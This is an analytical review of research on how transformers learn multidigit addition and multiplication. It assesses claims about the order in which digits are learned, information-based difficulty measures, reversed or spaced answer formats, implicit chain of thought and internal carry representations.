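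In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on a million products of two four-digit numbers. The model learned the eight answer digits in pairs from the outside in, starting with the first and last digits and ending with the middle two. The order was the same in all three training runs, which ended with 78%, 80% and 89% of whole answers correct. This is good evidence for the order that Deng and colleagues predicted.

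It is not good evidence for their view of what the model eventually learns. The trained network represented the carry into each column, and when Satariyan and colleagues replaced that internal state with one from another problem, the network often answered as if the carry had changed. A network can evidently learn the digits at the ends first and still learn something that resembles part of the ordinary procedure.

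Deng and colleagues do have separate evidence that models don't use the ordinary procedure. They fine-tuned models on partial products, such as 4 × 39 and 8 × 39 for the problem 48 × 39, and then tested them on the full multiplication. Accuracy fell for both models, whichever of the four multiplication methods the partial products came from. A model that multiplied by combining partial products ought to benefit from practising them. However, fine-tuning on one kind of question can damage a skill the model already has, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model never used the method.

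The format of the questions also mattered. Satariyan and colleagues' successful runs had a space token between digits. In a single run without the spaces, the network reached only 1% accuracy and never learned the middle digits. Subgroup quality and relative information gain were the same for both formats because the digits were the same, so neither measure could have predicted the difference.

The order of learning also doesn't show that short rules are the cause, because several other accounts predict a U-shaped pattern. Satariyan and colleagues, for example, count the pairs of input digits multiplied together in each column, and there are fewest pairs at the ends and most in the middle. This count explains the last digit well but the leading digit less well, because the leading digit is the final carry and can depend on every input digit.

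*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses sensitivity instead. For a yes-or-no output, sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. The paper draws on earlier findings that transformers have difficulty learning functions whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length. In binary multiplication, the middle digits of the product are the most sensitive, and accuracy dips there. Sensitivity handles the leading digit more naturally than a count of digits does, because changing a low digit of an operand can change the leading digit of the product but rarely does.

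Multiplying a long number, say one with 50 digits, by a single digit helps distinguish some of these accounts. Each middle digit of the product depends mainly on the multiplier, the digit in its own column and the carry from the column below. The tenth and twenty-fifth digits therefore have almost equally good short rules, and a model guided only by those rules should learn both digits at about the same time. Yet *Shattered Compositionality* reports that transformers learn the digits of such products from both ends at once. Something besides the quality of the short rules must affect the order, perhaps help from digits the model has already learned.

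### Subgroup entropy and the altered rules

Deng and colleagues propose subgroup entropy as a less compute-intensive way to forecast how many errors a model will make on a task. It is the entropy of the output digits over the whole dataset. They describe it as a sum over the output positions, but the totals they use are entropies of the complete answer. For the sum of two two-digit numbers, the entropies of the three output digits are 0.97, 3.32 and 3.32 bits, which add up to 7.61. The paper reports 7.21 bits, which is lower because the digits of an answer are not independent.

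To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned the same two models on two-digit questions whose answers followed an altered rule of arithmetic. In one version, 13 × 10 equalled 520. In the table, "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10, and the last two columns give the change in test accuracy relative to the ordinary rule.

| Rule | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
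|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | – | – |
| a + b + 1 | 7.21 | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| a + b + 15 | 7.21 | −0.9% | +0.1% |
| a + b + 115 | 7.21 | −1.4% | +0.7% |
| (a + b) mod 100 | 6.64 | +10.1% | +3.7% |
| (a + b) mod 50 | 5.64 | +13.1% | +6.7% |
| (a + b) mod 10 | 3.32 | +26.1% | +13.7% |
| a × b | 11.12 | – | – |
| a × b × 2 | 11.12 | −1.1% | −2.7% |
| a × b × 4 | 11.12 | −1.7% | +0.7% |
| a × b × 8 | 11.12 | +0.2% | −3.7% |
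| (a × b) mod 100 | 6.29 | +7.1% | +3.8% |
| (a × b) mod 50 | 5.35 | +12.1% | +5.3% |
| (a × b) mod 10 | 3.03 | +18.9% | +10.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed when the entropy stayed the same, and rose when the entropy fell. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models treat an altered rule much like the real one, as symbols to match up, and that entropy is a good estimate of difficulty.

The addition results alone are not enough to support the first conclusion. Adding 15 to every answer gives each sum a new label, and a model that only maps symbols should do equally well with the new labels. But a model that computes a + b and then adds 15 would do almost as well too. Multiplying by 8 is a more useful test, because the extra step should lower the accuracy of a model that computes the answer. Gemma's accuracy did not fall, and Llama's fell by 3.7 points. With a tenth of the 8,100 questions held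 back for testing, chance alone can produce a difference of two points or more, so this result is inconclusive.

The results for the remainders have a simpler explanation. The answer to (a + b) mod 10 is the last digit of a + b, so a model that gets the ordinary sum right also gets the remainder right. Accuracy has to go up when the test ignores the other digits. The rule also depends on only two of the four input digits, and each of their 100 combinations appears about 65 times in a training set of 6,480 questions. Subgroup quality would therefore predict the improvement without reference to entropy.

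The improvement does not closely follow the reduction in entropy. Taking the sum mod 100 removes 0.57 bits and raised Gemma's accuracy by 10.1 points. Taking the product mod 100 removes 4.83 bits, more than eight times as much, but raised it by only 7.1 points. Gemma's gain of 26.1 points on the last digit of a sum means that it got at most 74% of ordinary two-digit sums right after fine-tuning. The much smaller transformers that Baeumel and colleagues trained on three-digit addition solved every test problem when they read and wrote single digits, so the fine-tuned models were apparently still far from what training can achieve.

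The entropy of 0.97 bits for the leading digit of a sum (0.9710 in the paper) is correct for operands from 10 to 99, where exactly 40% of the sums are below 100. If every operand digit were uniform from 0 to 9, the entropy would be almost exactly 1 bit. The paper numbers digits from the right in its worked examples but from the left in its table of entropies, so its text describes the last digit of a sum as becoming more predictable when the constant grows, while citing figures for the leading digit. The entropy of the last digit stays at 3.32 bits as the constant grows.

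A more basic problem is that subgroup entropy depends only on the answers. If someone shuffled the answers to all 8,100 additions, there would be no rule left to learn, but the entropy would still be 7.21 bits. Even among tasks with sensible rules, the measure can rank an easy one as harder than a difficult one. Copying the first operand has 6.49 bits of entropy because there are 90 equally likely answers, while finding the last two digits of a product, (a × b) mod 100, has 6.29 bits. Deng and colleagues also use subgroup entropy to compare ways of writing out the steps of a multiplication, where the same objection applies.

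## The claim that correlations set the order of learning

Relative information gain and subgroup quality depend only on the questions and answers, so they don't change during training and can't show how learning one digit might help a model learn another. *Shattered Compositionality*, which Xingyu Zhao and three colleagues posted in January 2026, uses conditional mutual information for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues argue that a transformer first learns the correlations between single input digits and the answer, and that what it learns from these lets it use further correlations. If they are right, researchers could use the data to predict the whole order in which a model learns the digits.

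### Sums learned from the leading digit down

Zhao and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on a million sums of four random numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The transformer had six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, and it read and wrote one digit per token. During training, they regularly measured how often it got each digit of the sum wrong. Blind guessing gives an error rate of 90% for every digit except the leading one, where the rate is lower because that digit is never above 3.

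The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the last digit. The schoolbook method works in the opposite order because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right.

The model also writes the thousands digit first, which could explain the order of learning. To test this, the researchers reversed the answers, so that 1740 became 0471. The model then wrote the last digit first, so it had already written the lower digits when it reached each higher column. It still learned the thousands digit first and the last digit last, and it took longer overall to learn than with ordinary answers. The order of learning also stayed the same when the researchers scrambled the answer's digits in two other ways, and when they reversed the operands' digits.

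The model's answers were already close to the true sums while it was still getting the lower digits wrong. Its errors reached several hundred in the first 2,000 training steps, but mostly stayed below 100 after about 10,000 steps and below 20 after about 60,000. If the model was estimating the sum with gradually increasing precision, we would expect it to learn the digits from the leading one down.

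### What a digit reveals once we know the carry

To explain this order, Zhao and colleagues prove a theorem about sums of four random three-digit numbers. A single digit of one operand gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum, but none about the hundreds, tens or ones digit. An operand's digit does give information about the sum's digit in the same column if we also know the carry out of that column.

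The measure they use is conditional mutual information, which is the information X gives about Y when we already know Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

The thousands digit is the exception because it depends on the size of the whole sum. Changing an operand's hundreds digit from 0 to 9 raises some sums from below 1,000 to above it. The hundreds digit of one operand gives about 0.16 bits of information about the sum's thousands digit, while the operand's tens and ones digits give far less.

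The zeros for the other places have the same cause as the zero for the last digit of a two-number sum. The unknown digits make every result digit equally likely, and a carry from a lower place does not change that.

The carry out of the column breaks this symmetry. Suppose a column carries nothing out, so its total is at most 9. If one operand has a 9 there, the other digits and the incoming carry must all be 0, and the sum's digit must be 9. If that operand has a 0 there instead, the sum's digit can be anything from 0 to 9.

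Adding two numbers is simpler, and we can work out the amounts by hand. Of the hundred pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry.

| What we know | Uncertainty about the sum's last digit (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.322 |
| One operand's last digit | 3.322 |
| The carry | 3.038 |
| The carry and one operand's last digit | 2.613 |
| Both operands' last digits | 0 |

On its own, one operand's last digit gives 0 bits of information about the sum's last digit, but it gives about 0.42 bits once we know whether the last digits produce a carry. When there is a carry and one operand ends in 1, the other must end in 9, so the sum ends in 0. If it ends in 5 instead, the other can end in 5 to 9, so the sum can end in any digit from 0 to 4.

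This only helps a model that can work out the carry before it can work out the last digit. That is plausible, because the carry depends on whether the two digits add up to at least 10, not on their exact total. An operand ending in 8 produces a carry 80% of the time, and one ending in 1 only 10% of the time. On average, one operand's last digit gives 0.28 bits of information about the carry, so a model can start learning the carry from single digits. Learning the carry is also useful because the tens digit depends on it.

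*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in a two-number sum, the carry into a column depends only on the column immediately below unless the two digits there add up to 9. That happens one time in ten. A model that always assumed no carry in those cases would still get each higher digit right about 95% of the time, without needing to know the exact digit in the column below.

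With four numbers, the conditional information is much smaller. In the last column it is about 0.05 bits, an eighth of the amount for two numbers, because three digits remain unknown instead of one. It is about the same in every column, so it does not explain why the tens digit is learned before the last digit. To explain this order, Zhao and colleagues must also assume that a model has to learn a column's higher neighbour before it can use the carry between them.

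### Why the matching curves are weak evidence

Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation by calculating the same quantities from the probabilities the model gave to each digit during training. For each place, they compared the information in the model's predictions with the information in the data. The two became equal at about the time the training loss dropped sharply and the model began to get that digit right. The researchers call this correlational matching.

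However, any model that gets a digit right must match the data in this way. If its predictions are the same as the correct answers, any statistic calculated from the predictions is the same too. A program that used the schoolbook method would match perfectly, and so would a table of memorized answers.

The comparison would be better evidence if the model had matched the data before it got the digit right. In a two-number sum, a model that used only the carry and one operand's last digit would get the sum's last digit wrong 81% of the time, but its loss would be about 0.7 bits lower than with guessing. A plateau in the loss at that level would suggest that the model was using this partial information. The paper reports instead that the information and error changed at the same time.

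The result also depends on which variable the researchers treat as known. They chose the carry, which is never in the model's input. When a model writes an ordinary answer from left to right, its input includes the next higher digit of the answer. If we condition on that digit instead, an operand's digit gives exactly zero information in the tens and ones places. Knowing that the tens digit of a sum is 4 does not reveal whether the ones column produced a carry, unless we also know the operands' tens digits. An operand's digit still gives some information in the hundreds place, because the thousands digit of the sum is the carry out of the hundreds.

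Zhao and colleagues also tried this version and report that the model's curves again reached the data's values as the errors fell. For two of the three places, the data's value was zero, so there was no information to exploit. Since the curves matched there too, the match cannot show that the model learned by exploiting information.

### Removing a digit from training

The better evidence comes from experiments that interfere with one digit of the answer and check whether the model can still learn the others. The researchers either replaced that digit with a random one in every training answer, or left the answers correct but removed the digit's contribution to the loss.

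| Answer format | Change to training | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Random thousands digit | Hundreds, tens and last digit all stayed near 90% error |
| Reversed | Random hundreds digit | Tens error stayed above 20%, and the model never learned the last digit |
| Reversed | Random tens digit | The model learned all the others |
| Reversed | Random last digit | The model learned all the others without difficulty |
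| Reversed | No loss on the thousands digit | Hundreds, tens and last digit all stayed near 90% error |
| Reversed | No loss on the hundreds digit | Tens and last digit stayed near 90% error, and the thousands digit improved but remained unreliable |
| Ordinary | Random thousands digit | The model learned none of the lower digits |
| Ordinary | Random hundreds digit | The model learned the tens and last digits, but took about five times as long |

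In the most convincing experiment, the researchers removed the loss on the thousands digit and kept the answers reversed. The model output the thousands digit last, so its inputs when predicting the lower digits were unchanged. The training answers were also correct, which rules out random labels as the cause. The only difference was that errors on the thousands digit no longer adjusted the network's weights. Without those adjustments, the model was still guessing the other three digits after 800,000 steps.

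The theorem explains this well. The thousands digit is the only part of the answer that a model can predict better than chance from a single input digit. Even three of the four operands' last digits don't help predict the answer's last digit, so a model gains nothing until it combines all four. Removing the thousands digit therefore leaves no part that the model could learn gradually.

The rest of the table does not fit a strict chain in which each digit makes the next one learnable. With a random tens digit, the model never had to predict the digit that depends most directly on the carry out of the last column, but it still learned the last digit, possibly because this carry occasionally affects the hundreds digit too and so was still useful for prediction. For ordinary answers, a random hundreds digit delayed learning of the lower digits but did not prevent it.

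Removing the loss on the hundreds digit also made the model worse at the thousands digit. This may be a side effect of the method. A model not trained on the hundreds digit may output anything there, and in the reversed format that output becomes part of the input for predicting the thousands digit.

The experiments do not establish how learning the thousands digit helps the model learn the lower digits. The model may have learned to represent carries, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. Or it may have learned to estimate the sum, at first roughly and then more finely, which would fit the steadily shrinking errors. Under either explanation, the model should do worse on the lower digits if training does not push it to learn the thousands digit. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to look for the carries inside the network.

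Some evidence suggests that two-number addition does not need this kind of start. Xu and colleagues describe experiments in which transformers learned addition modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of the sum. These transformers never see a leading digit that single input digits can help predict, but they learn the task well enough to add longer numbers too. The last digit of a two-number sum depends on only two digits, so it may be easy enough to learn directly. The dependence on the thousands digit could therefore be specific to sums of more than two numbers.

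### Correlation and procedure

Zhao and colleagues conclude that matching correlations, "rather than causal or procedural composition", shapes how the models learn. This contrast seems too sharp, because the carry is a step in the ordinary method of addition. A model that uses carries to find the lower digits has learned part of that method, even if it learned the parts in an unusual order. The order in which a model learns the digits also doesn't determine how it computes them once trained.

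The trained models did well on sums in which every column produces the largest possible carry. Such sums are rare in random training data, and a collection of rough correlations should get them wrong. Models trained on two, three and four operands got 99.99%, 99.48% and 95.17% of them right. The researchers had selected models with more than 97% accuracy on ordinary sums, so the four-operand model was probably somewhat worse on the large-carry sums, but it had clearly learned about carries.

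The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that skills a model learns in parallel can interfere with each other. The evidence comes mainly from tasks in which the model compares or sorts numbers. In the addition experiments, what the model learns about the higher digits helps it with the lower ones, which is close to the opposite of interference.

### How widely the order holds

Zhao and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with different random seeds and with models of 20 million and 100 million parameters. The order of learning was the same each time, although the larger models needed more training steps. They also fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text. It got no sums right before fine-tuning and had not reached full accuracy after 200,000 training steps, but it also learned the leading digit first. Training on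 sums with the intermediate steps written out sped up learning but did not produce the schoolbook order.

The paper gives no error bars for its main results. Error bars matter less for a pattern this regular than for a small difference in accuracy or an intermediate result, such as the partial recovery of the tens digit when the hundreds digit was random.

One check changed the positional encoding, which is how a transformer represents each token's position in the sequence. With either of two common alternatives, the models learned the thousands, hundreds and tens digits in the usual order but had still not learned the last digit after more than two million steps. Getting the tens digit right requires the carry out of the last column, so these models seem to have had the information that should have made the last digit easier, but they did not use it. Having conditional information available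 is evidently not enough for a model to learn a digit.

One kind of model, the encoder-only next-token predictor, departed from the order. Each token in its context can attend to all the others, including later ones, whereas tokens in an ordinary language model can attend only to earlier ones. This model also learned the two highest digits first, but its error on the last digit eventually fell below its error on the tens digit. The data were of the same kind, so the difference must come from the architecture.

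### Multiplication from both ends

For multiplication, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, as in 345901 × 8 = 2767208. The model learned the last digit early, while it was also learning the leading digits, and then learned the remaining digits from both ends inwards. The result was the same for numbers of up to 50 digits and for several ways of ordering the answer's digits.

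We would expect this difference from addition based on the information in single digits. In a sum, only the leading digit is statistically related to any single digit of the operands. In a product, the last digit is too, so a model can start at either end. This comparison between tasks supports the role of correlations better than the matching curves do, because we can work out both predictions before training a model.

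Conditional information also gives a reason for learning to spread inwards, which the quality of short rules could not explain. Among the leading digits, each one the model gets right narrows the range of possible products. Among the final digits, the model can work out the carry from one column and use it in the next.

The researchers' measure fits only one of these directions. For every digit below the leading one, they condition on the carry out of its column, which is the relevant carry for a model working downwards. A model working upwards from the last digit would instead have the carry into the column. The curves still match at both ends, as they would for any model that had learned those digits.

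The exact zeros in the addition theorem do not apply to multiplication either. For example, a multiplier of 0 makes every digit of the product 0, so the multiplier alone gives some information about the middle digits. The order of learning in multiplication therefore cannot come from digits being completely uninformative without a carry.

### Whether reversed answers help

The finding that reversed answers slow down training conflicts with earlier work. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model of the same design on sums of two numbers with up to three digits. With ordinary answers, its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it reached almost 100%, and most of the improvement came suddenly at around 2,500 examples.

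Lee and colleagues explain this by how much of the input is needed to compute each digit. An algorithm that writes the leading digit first needs every digit of both operands, since a carry can travel from the last column to the first. If it writes the last digit first, it needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous column at each step.

This argument concerns the worst case, whereas training reduces the average loss. Carries rarely travel far, so a model can usually predict the leading digit from the leftmost one or two columns. The leading digit may be the easiest to learn approximately and the hardest to get right every time. A model could then learn it first and still make more mistakes on whole answers when it has to write that digit first.

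The two papers also measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy a model could reach with a limited number of examples, while Zhao and colleagues gave their model a million examples and compared how many steps it took. Ordinary answers could need more data but fewer steps. Lee and colleagues did not report the order in which their model learned the digits, so their results do not contradict that part of the claim.

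The number of operands probably matters as well. With reversed answers, the model starts with the last digit, which depends on two input digits in one experiment and four in the other. Once the carry is known, a single digit also gives about eight times as much information with two operands as with four. Reversing the answer makes each step depend on a single column, but this helps less if the column is hard to learn. However, Zhao and colleagues also trained models on two operands and again found that they learned the leading digit first in both formats, so fewer operands alone did not change the order.

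Two other details complicate the comparison. Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign before and after each reversed example but not the ordinary ones. They had found earlier that padding the numbers with zeros improved results in both formats, and that a single symbol could replace the padding, so the ordinary format may have been at a disadvantage. They also chose their examples so that sums with zero, one, two and three carries were equally common. This makes the digits of the two operands slightly dependent on each other, so the theorem's exact zeros no longer hold.

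For multiplication, the evidence favours reversed answers. Qiu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. With three attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), it got 89.8% of ordinary answers right and 99.8% of reversed ones. When both numbers had several digits, reversing the answer raised a deeper model's accuracy from 79.1% to 99.9%. The slower training that Zhao and colleagues observed for four-number addition therefore does not look like a general disadvantage of reversed answers.

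### What separate loss curves can show

Other researchers have tracked the loss on each digit in smaller models, and not all their results match the leading-to-last order that Zhao and colleagues found for both two and four operands. Qiu and colleagues report that their one-layer model learned the last digit of five-digit sums much faster than the others. They attribute this to the last digit being the only one that needs no carry.

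The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez gave a result between the two. It learned the leading digit of the sum first, and at the end of training its loss was highest on the tens digit, at 0.046. The loss was lower on the higher digits, at 0.008 for the hundreds, 0.003 for the thousands and less than 0.001 for the two highest digits. It was also low on the last digit, at 0.001. Apart from the last digit, these losses follow the order that Zhao and colleagues describe.

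Quirke and Barez found a different order of learning from Qiu and colleagues, and the difference is hard to explain by the information in the data. Both studies used one-layer models, sums of two five-digit numbers and answers written from left to right. Quirke and Barez included extra examples of long chains of carries, which changes the digit statistics somewhat, but it isn't obvious why this should make the leading digit easier. If experiments this similar can produce different orders, a forecast based on the data alone will sometimes be wrong.

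These studies also divided the training questions by what each column requires, and found that models learned the steps within a column in an order similar to how they are taught. Quirke and Barez found that columns with no incoming carry improved sooner than columns with one. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, the loss fell first for single-digit products that produce no carry, then for products that do produce one and for the carries themselves. The model learned to add carries to the next column only after it could compute them, and it was slowest on columns that both receive a carry and pass one on.

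Quirke and Barez, like Qiu and colleagues, take the separate curves as a sign that a model learns each digit semi-independently. The curves show that the digits improve at different times, but one digit may still depend on what the model has learned from another. In the four-number experiments, the digits also improved at different times, but removing the thousands digit from the loss stopped the model from learning the rest. Zhao and colleagues report removing digits from the loss only for sums of four numbers. The same test on a two-number model would show whether its digits are close to independent, and the results for addition modulo 100 suggest that the model would still learn the lower digits.

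## The claim that the training method decides whether middle digits are learned

Every score described so far is computed from the distribution of questions and answers, so it is the same for two models trained on the same questions and answers. If one model learns the middle digits of a product and the other never does, the scores can't fully explain the difference.

The question contains all the information needed to predict the middle digits. It determines every digit of the product, so all the operand digits together score 1 for the middle digits too. A low score for one or two operand digits means only that no small part of the question helps much. The main rival explanation for why models fail on the middle digits is that ordinary training doesn't find a computation that combines enough operand digits at once.

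### Three ways to train on the same questions

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The University of Chicago article mentioned earlier describes the same work. The main model had two layers and four attention heads, and it read and wrote every number with the last digit first. The training set contained 80,800 questions.

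With ordinary training on questions and answers, the two-layer model got about 1% of whole answers right. Extending training from 13 passes through the data to 60 made no difference, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer model got 100% right with implicit chain of thought and 99% with ordinary training plus one added loss.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In implicit chain of thought, the steps appear only during training. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the idea by training one network to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They first train a model to write the steps and then the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360 and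 the answer is 408. They then delete the first token of the steps, continue training, and repeat until the model has to answer without writing any steps.

Each deletion suddenly makes the task harder. To keep training stable, the researchers reset the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights) after every deletion. About 2% of the time they also delete more tokens than the schedule requires, which prepares the model for the next stage. Accuracy was lower when they left out either measure.

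They used 808,000 questions to train GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. It got 29% of four-digit multiplications right after ordinary training and 100% after training that gradually removed steps. With nine-digit operands, the figures were 0% and 99%. The method reached its limit at eleven digits, where the model still needed some of the steps.

The 29% is far above the 1% that Bai and colleagues found for ordinary training. GPT-2 Small had already trained on ordinary text, and it received ten times as many questions. MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, did better still without written steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite 80% for its 100-million-parameter version and 95% for its 2-billion-parameter version. So ordinary training doesn't always fail at this task, and Bai and colleagues' remark that "scaling does not help" seems to hold only for the models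 and data they tried.

### Which digits the failing model learned

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss on each answer digit. Under ordinary training, the model learned the last two digits and the leading digit almost immediately, and the hundreds digit some time later. It never learned the four remaining digits, the thousands through the millions. This pattern resembles the U-shaped accuracy of the fine-tuned models described earlier.

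Under ordinary training, the model learned the hundreds digit but never learned the millions digit. A forecast based on relative information gain, or on the number of digits in a rule, would have put the millions digit first. No one or two operand digits give the hundreds digit a score above 0.01. Even the last two digits of both operands leave all ten values equally likely in 72% of cases, so a model needs six input digits to determine the hundreds digit. The millions digit is the second digit of an eight-digit product, and the operands' leading digits give it a score of about 0.09.

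The answer format probably explains this. The model wrote the last digit first, so it could work upwards from the columns it had already finished. But it had to write the millions digit before the leading digit, and knowing the leading digit would have narrowed the choice. GPT-4 wrote the leading digit first and had little trouble with the second digit, even in longer products.

The paper reports that the model got 81% of its digits right, which is puzzling because a model that predicted four digits perfectly and guessed the other four at random would get 55%. Perhaps the count includes tokens other than the eight answer digits. Or the model may have predicted some of the digits it "never learned" better than chance, most likely the higher ones, which it could narrow down by estimating the size of the product.

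### How the successful model finds a middle digit

To find a middle digit, a model has to add the digit products in that column to the carry from the column below. Bai and colleagues call this total the running sum. In 8331 × 5015, for example, the products in the thousands column are 8 × 5, 3 × 1, 3 × 0 and 1 × 5, which add up to 48. The hundreds column carries 1, so the running sum is 49. The thousands digit of the answer is 9, with 4 to carry.

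The model trained with implicit chain of thought collects these products in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head attends mainly to two digits, one from each operand, and the model stores the result in its internal state at the current token. In the second layer, when the model is about to output an answer digit, the heads read from the few earlier tokens that hold the pairs needed for that digit.

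For the hundreds digit, it draws on at least three stored results:

- At the units digit of the second operand, it stored that digit together with the hundreds digit of the first operand.
- At the hundreds digit of the second operand, it stored the other two pairs in the hundreds column.
- At the units digit of the answer, it stored the two pairs in the tens column, which it needs for the carry.

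Bai and colleagues describe the stored results as products, but an attention head only outputs a weighted average of its inputs. That average identifies which two digits are present, and a later part of the network still has to turn the pair into a product.

Two tests suggest that the failing model had no such mechanism. In the first, the researchers changed one operand digit and measured how much the model's preference for each answer digit shifted. In the successful model, the lower operand digits affected the middle of the answer, as they should, but much of that effect was missing in the failing model. The second test used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to recover a value from a network's internal state. The probe recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model.

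The researchers then attached a similar formula to two attention heads in the second layer and trained the model both to match the running sum in every column and to predict the answer. The model never saw written steps. It learned the last two digits and the leading digit first, as the failing model had, but then continued inwards, learning the hundred-thousands digit last.

### Why the running sum is easier to learn than the digit

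The added loss changes how much a partial computation lowers the total loss. It gives the network no new information, because the question already determines the running sum.

The table shows this for a column that sums four products of digits, such as the thousands column of a four-digit multiplication. The values leave out the carry from lower columns and are based on every operand digit from 0 to 9 being equally likely.

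| Products the model can compute | Uncertainty about the column's answer digit (bits) | Squared error on the column's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.319 | 100% |
| One of four | 3.310 | 75% |
| Two of four | 3.272 | 50% |
| Three of four | 3.034 | 25% |
| All four | 0 | 0% |

Learning to compute three of the four products can lower a network's loss on the answer digit by only 0.29 bits, less than a tenth of the possible reduction. The rest of the reduction comes when the network learns the last product. If the network is instead trained to predict the column's total, each product it learns removes the same share of the error.

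The total is also easy to approximate without multiplying. Adding the eight operand digits in the column and scaling the result removes 83% of the squared error. This estimate is typically still off by about 16, so it is useless for predicting the answer digit. But the network can start improving immediately and continue in small steps.

These figures support the information scores more than Bai and colleagues acknowledge. One operand digit accounts for about 10% of the variation in the column's total but gives only about 0.003 bits about the answer digit. Anyone who calculated both numbers before training could have predicted that the running sum would be a good target and the answer digit a bad one. On this view, ordinary training gets stuck because the data lack partial information. The experiments on four-number addition fit this view, since the model could not learn the lower digits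 without the one digit that offered a gradual start.

### Whether distance is the problem

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to "long-range dependencies". The distance between the relevant digits in the text can't be the main difficulty, although the term suggests it is. In their format, the last digit of the first operand is the first token, further from the answer than any other digit. Every model learned the product's last digit almost immediately, even though it depends on that token.

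The number of partial products that overlap in a column explains which digits are learned better than the training method does. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* tested one-layer models on five-digit multiplication in which the second number had three zeros in the middle, as in 40007. The partial products then overlap only in the two middle digits of the ten-digit answer. With ordinary answers, the model's accuracy was 40% and 29% on those digits and at least 85% on the other eight.

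Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that long-range dependency comes from writing the operands in a row and asking a transformer for the product, not from multiplication itself. Wei instead arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the 321-parameter network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in the tests.

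The result shows that multiplication can consist entirely of simple local steps, as it does on paper. It is much weaker evidence about learning from questions and answers, because Wei's grid starts with all the digit products already computed, and the training data contain the correct next state of the grid for every intermediate step. This is even more help than a written chain of thought provides. A transformer with the same grid and training also learned the individual steps perfectly, but failed when it had to apply them repeatedly to larger grids. Since the data were the same, this failure does come from the architecture.

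### Changing only the format

Implicit chain of thought and the running-sum loss both add training targets. A stricter test of the same-data argument would keep the numbers and the targets the same.

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues came close to this in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023). They trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. They wrote the numbers in four ways and had the model answer without intermediate steps.

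| Format | Two four-digit operands | Two five-digit operands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed answer | 28% | 2% |
| Zeros in front, so that all numbers have equal length | 73% | 59% |
| Both changes | 100% | 100% |

If we identify digits by their place value, the information scores are the same in all four rows. The zeros help because they keep each place value in the same position in the text, so the model doesn't have to work out where each number begins. With both changes and training on numbers of up to 15 digits, a model of this size multiplied 12-digit numbers almost perfectly. This seems to me the strongest evidence against treating low scores as a limit on what a transformer can learn.

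The spaces that Satariyan and colleagues put between digits had a similar effect. Their best model got 89% of four-digit multiplications right with the spaces and 1% without them. It had 4.8 million parameters and succeeded without reversed answers, writing the leading digit first. The spaces gave it additional tokens to predict, but a space always follows a digit, so those tokens give no information about the product.

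The extra tokens add computation, because the network processes every token. They also give the model a separate place to work out each digit. A transformer predicts each token from its internal state at the token before. Without spaces, the model must use its state at one answer digit both to represent that digit and to work out the next one. With spaces, it can work out the next digit at the space. Satariyan and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the improvement, but they have not tested it against alternatives such as the additional computation or easier alignment of the digits.

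Separate space tokens are not always necessary. Shen and colleagues also put a space before each digit, but the usual GPT-2 tokenizer merges the space and the digit into one token. Their models apparently had no separate token position for computing a digit before writing it, and still reached 100% accuracy.

Satariyan and colleagues trained the version without spaces only once, which weakens their comparison. That run lasted twice as many steps as the successful runs, so it didn't fail because it stopped too early. But it may have failed because of unlucky starting weights, and comparing three runs with spaces to one without can't rule that out.

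Their choice of questions may also have helped. They made every number of carries, from none to seven, common in the training data, which increased the share of easy questions whose column sums never reach 10. With random four-digit operands, questions with few carries are rare, although they say the rare ones are those with many. Both formats appear to have used this mixture, so it can't explain the gap between them, but the spaces might help less with uniformly random questions.

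### The carry as an angle

Satariyan and colleagues then looked for the carry inside the successful models. A network's internal state at a token is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in many dimensions. They collected these points at the space characters just before each answer digit and projected them onto the few directions that best showed their structure.

For each middle column, the points formed a ring. After the fourth of the six layers, a point's position around the ring for the thousands column matched the carry into that column, which ranged up to 30 in the data. Questions with no carries filled only a short arc of the ring, while questions with many carries filled nearly all of it. By the last layer, the points had grouped by answer digit and no longer followed the carry.

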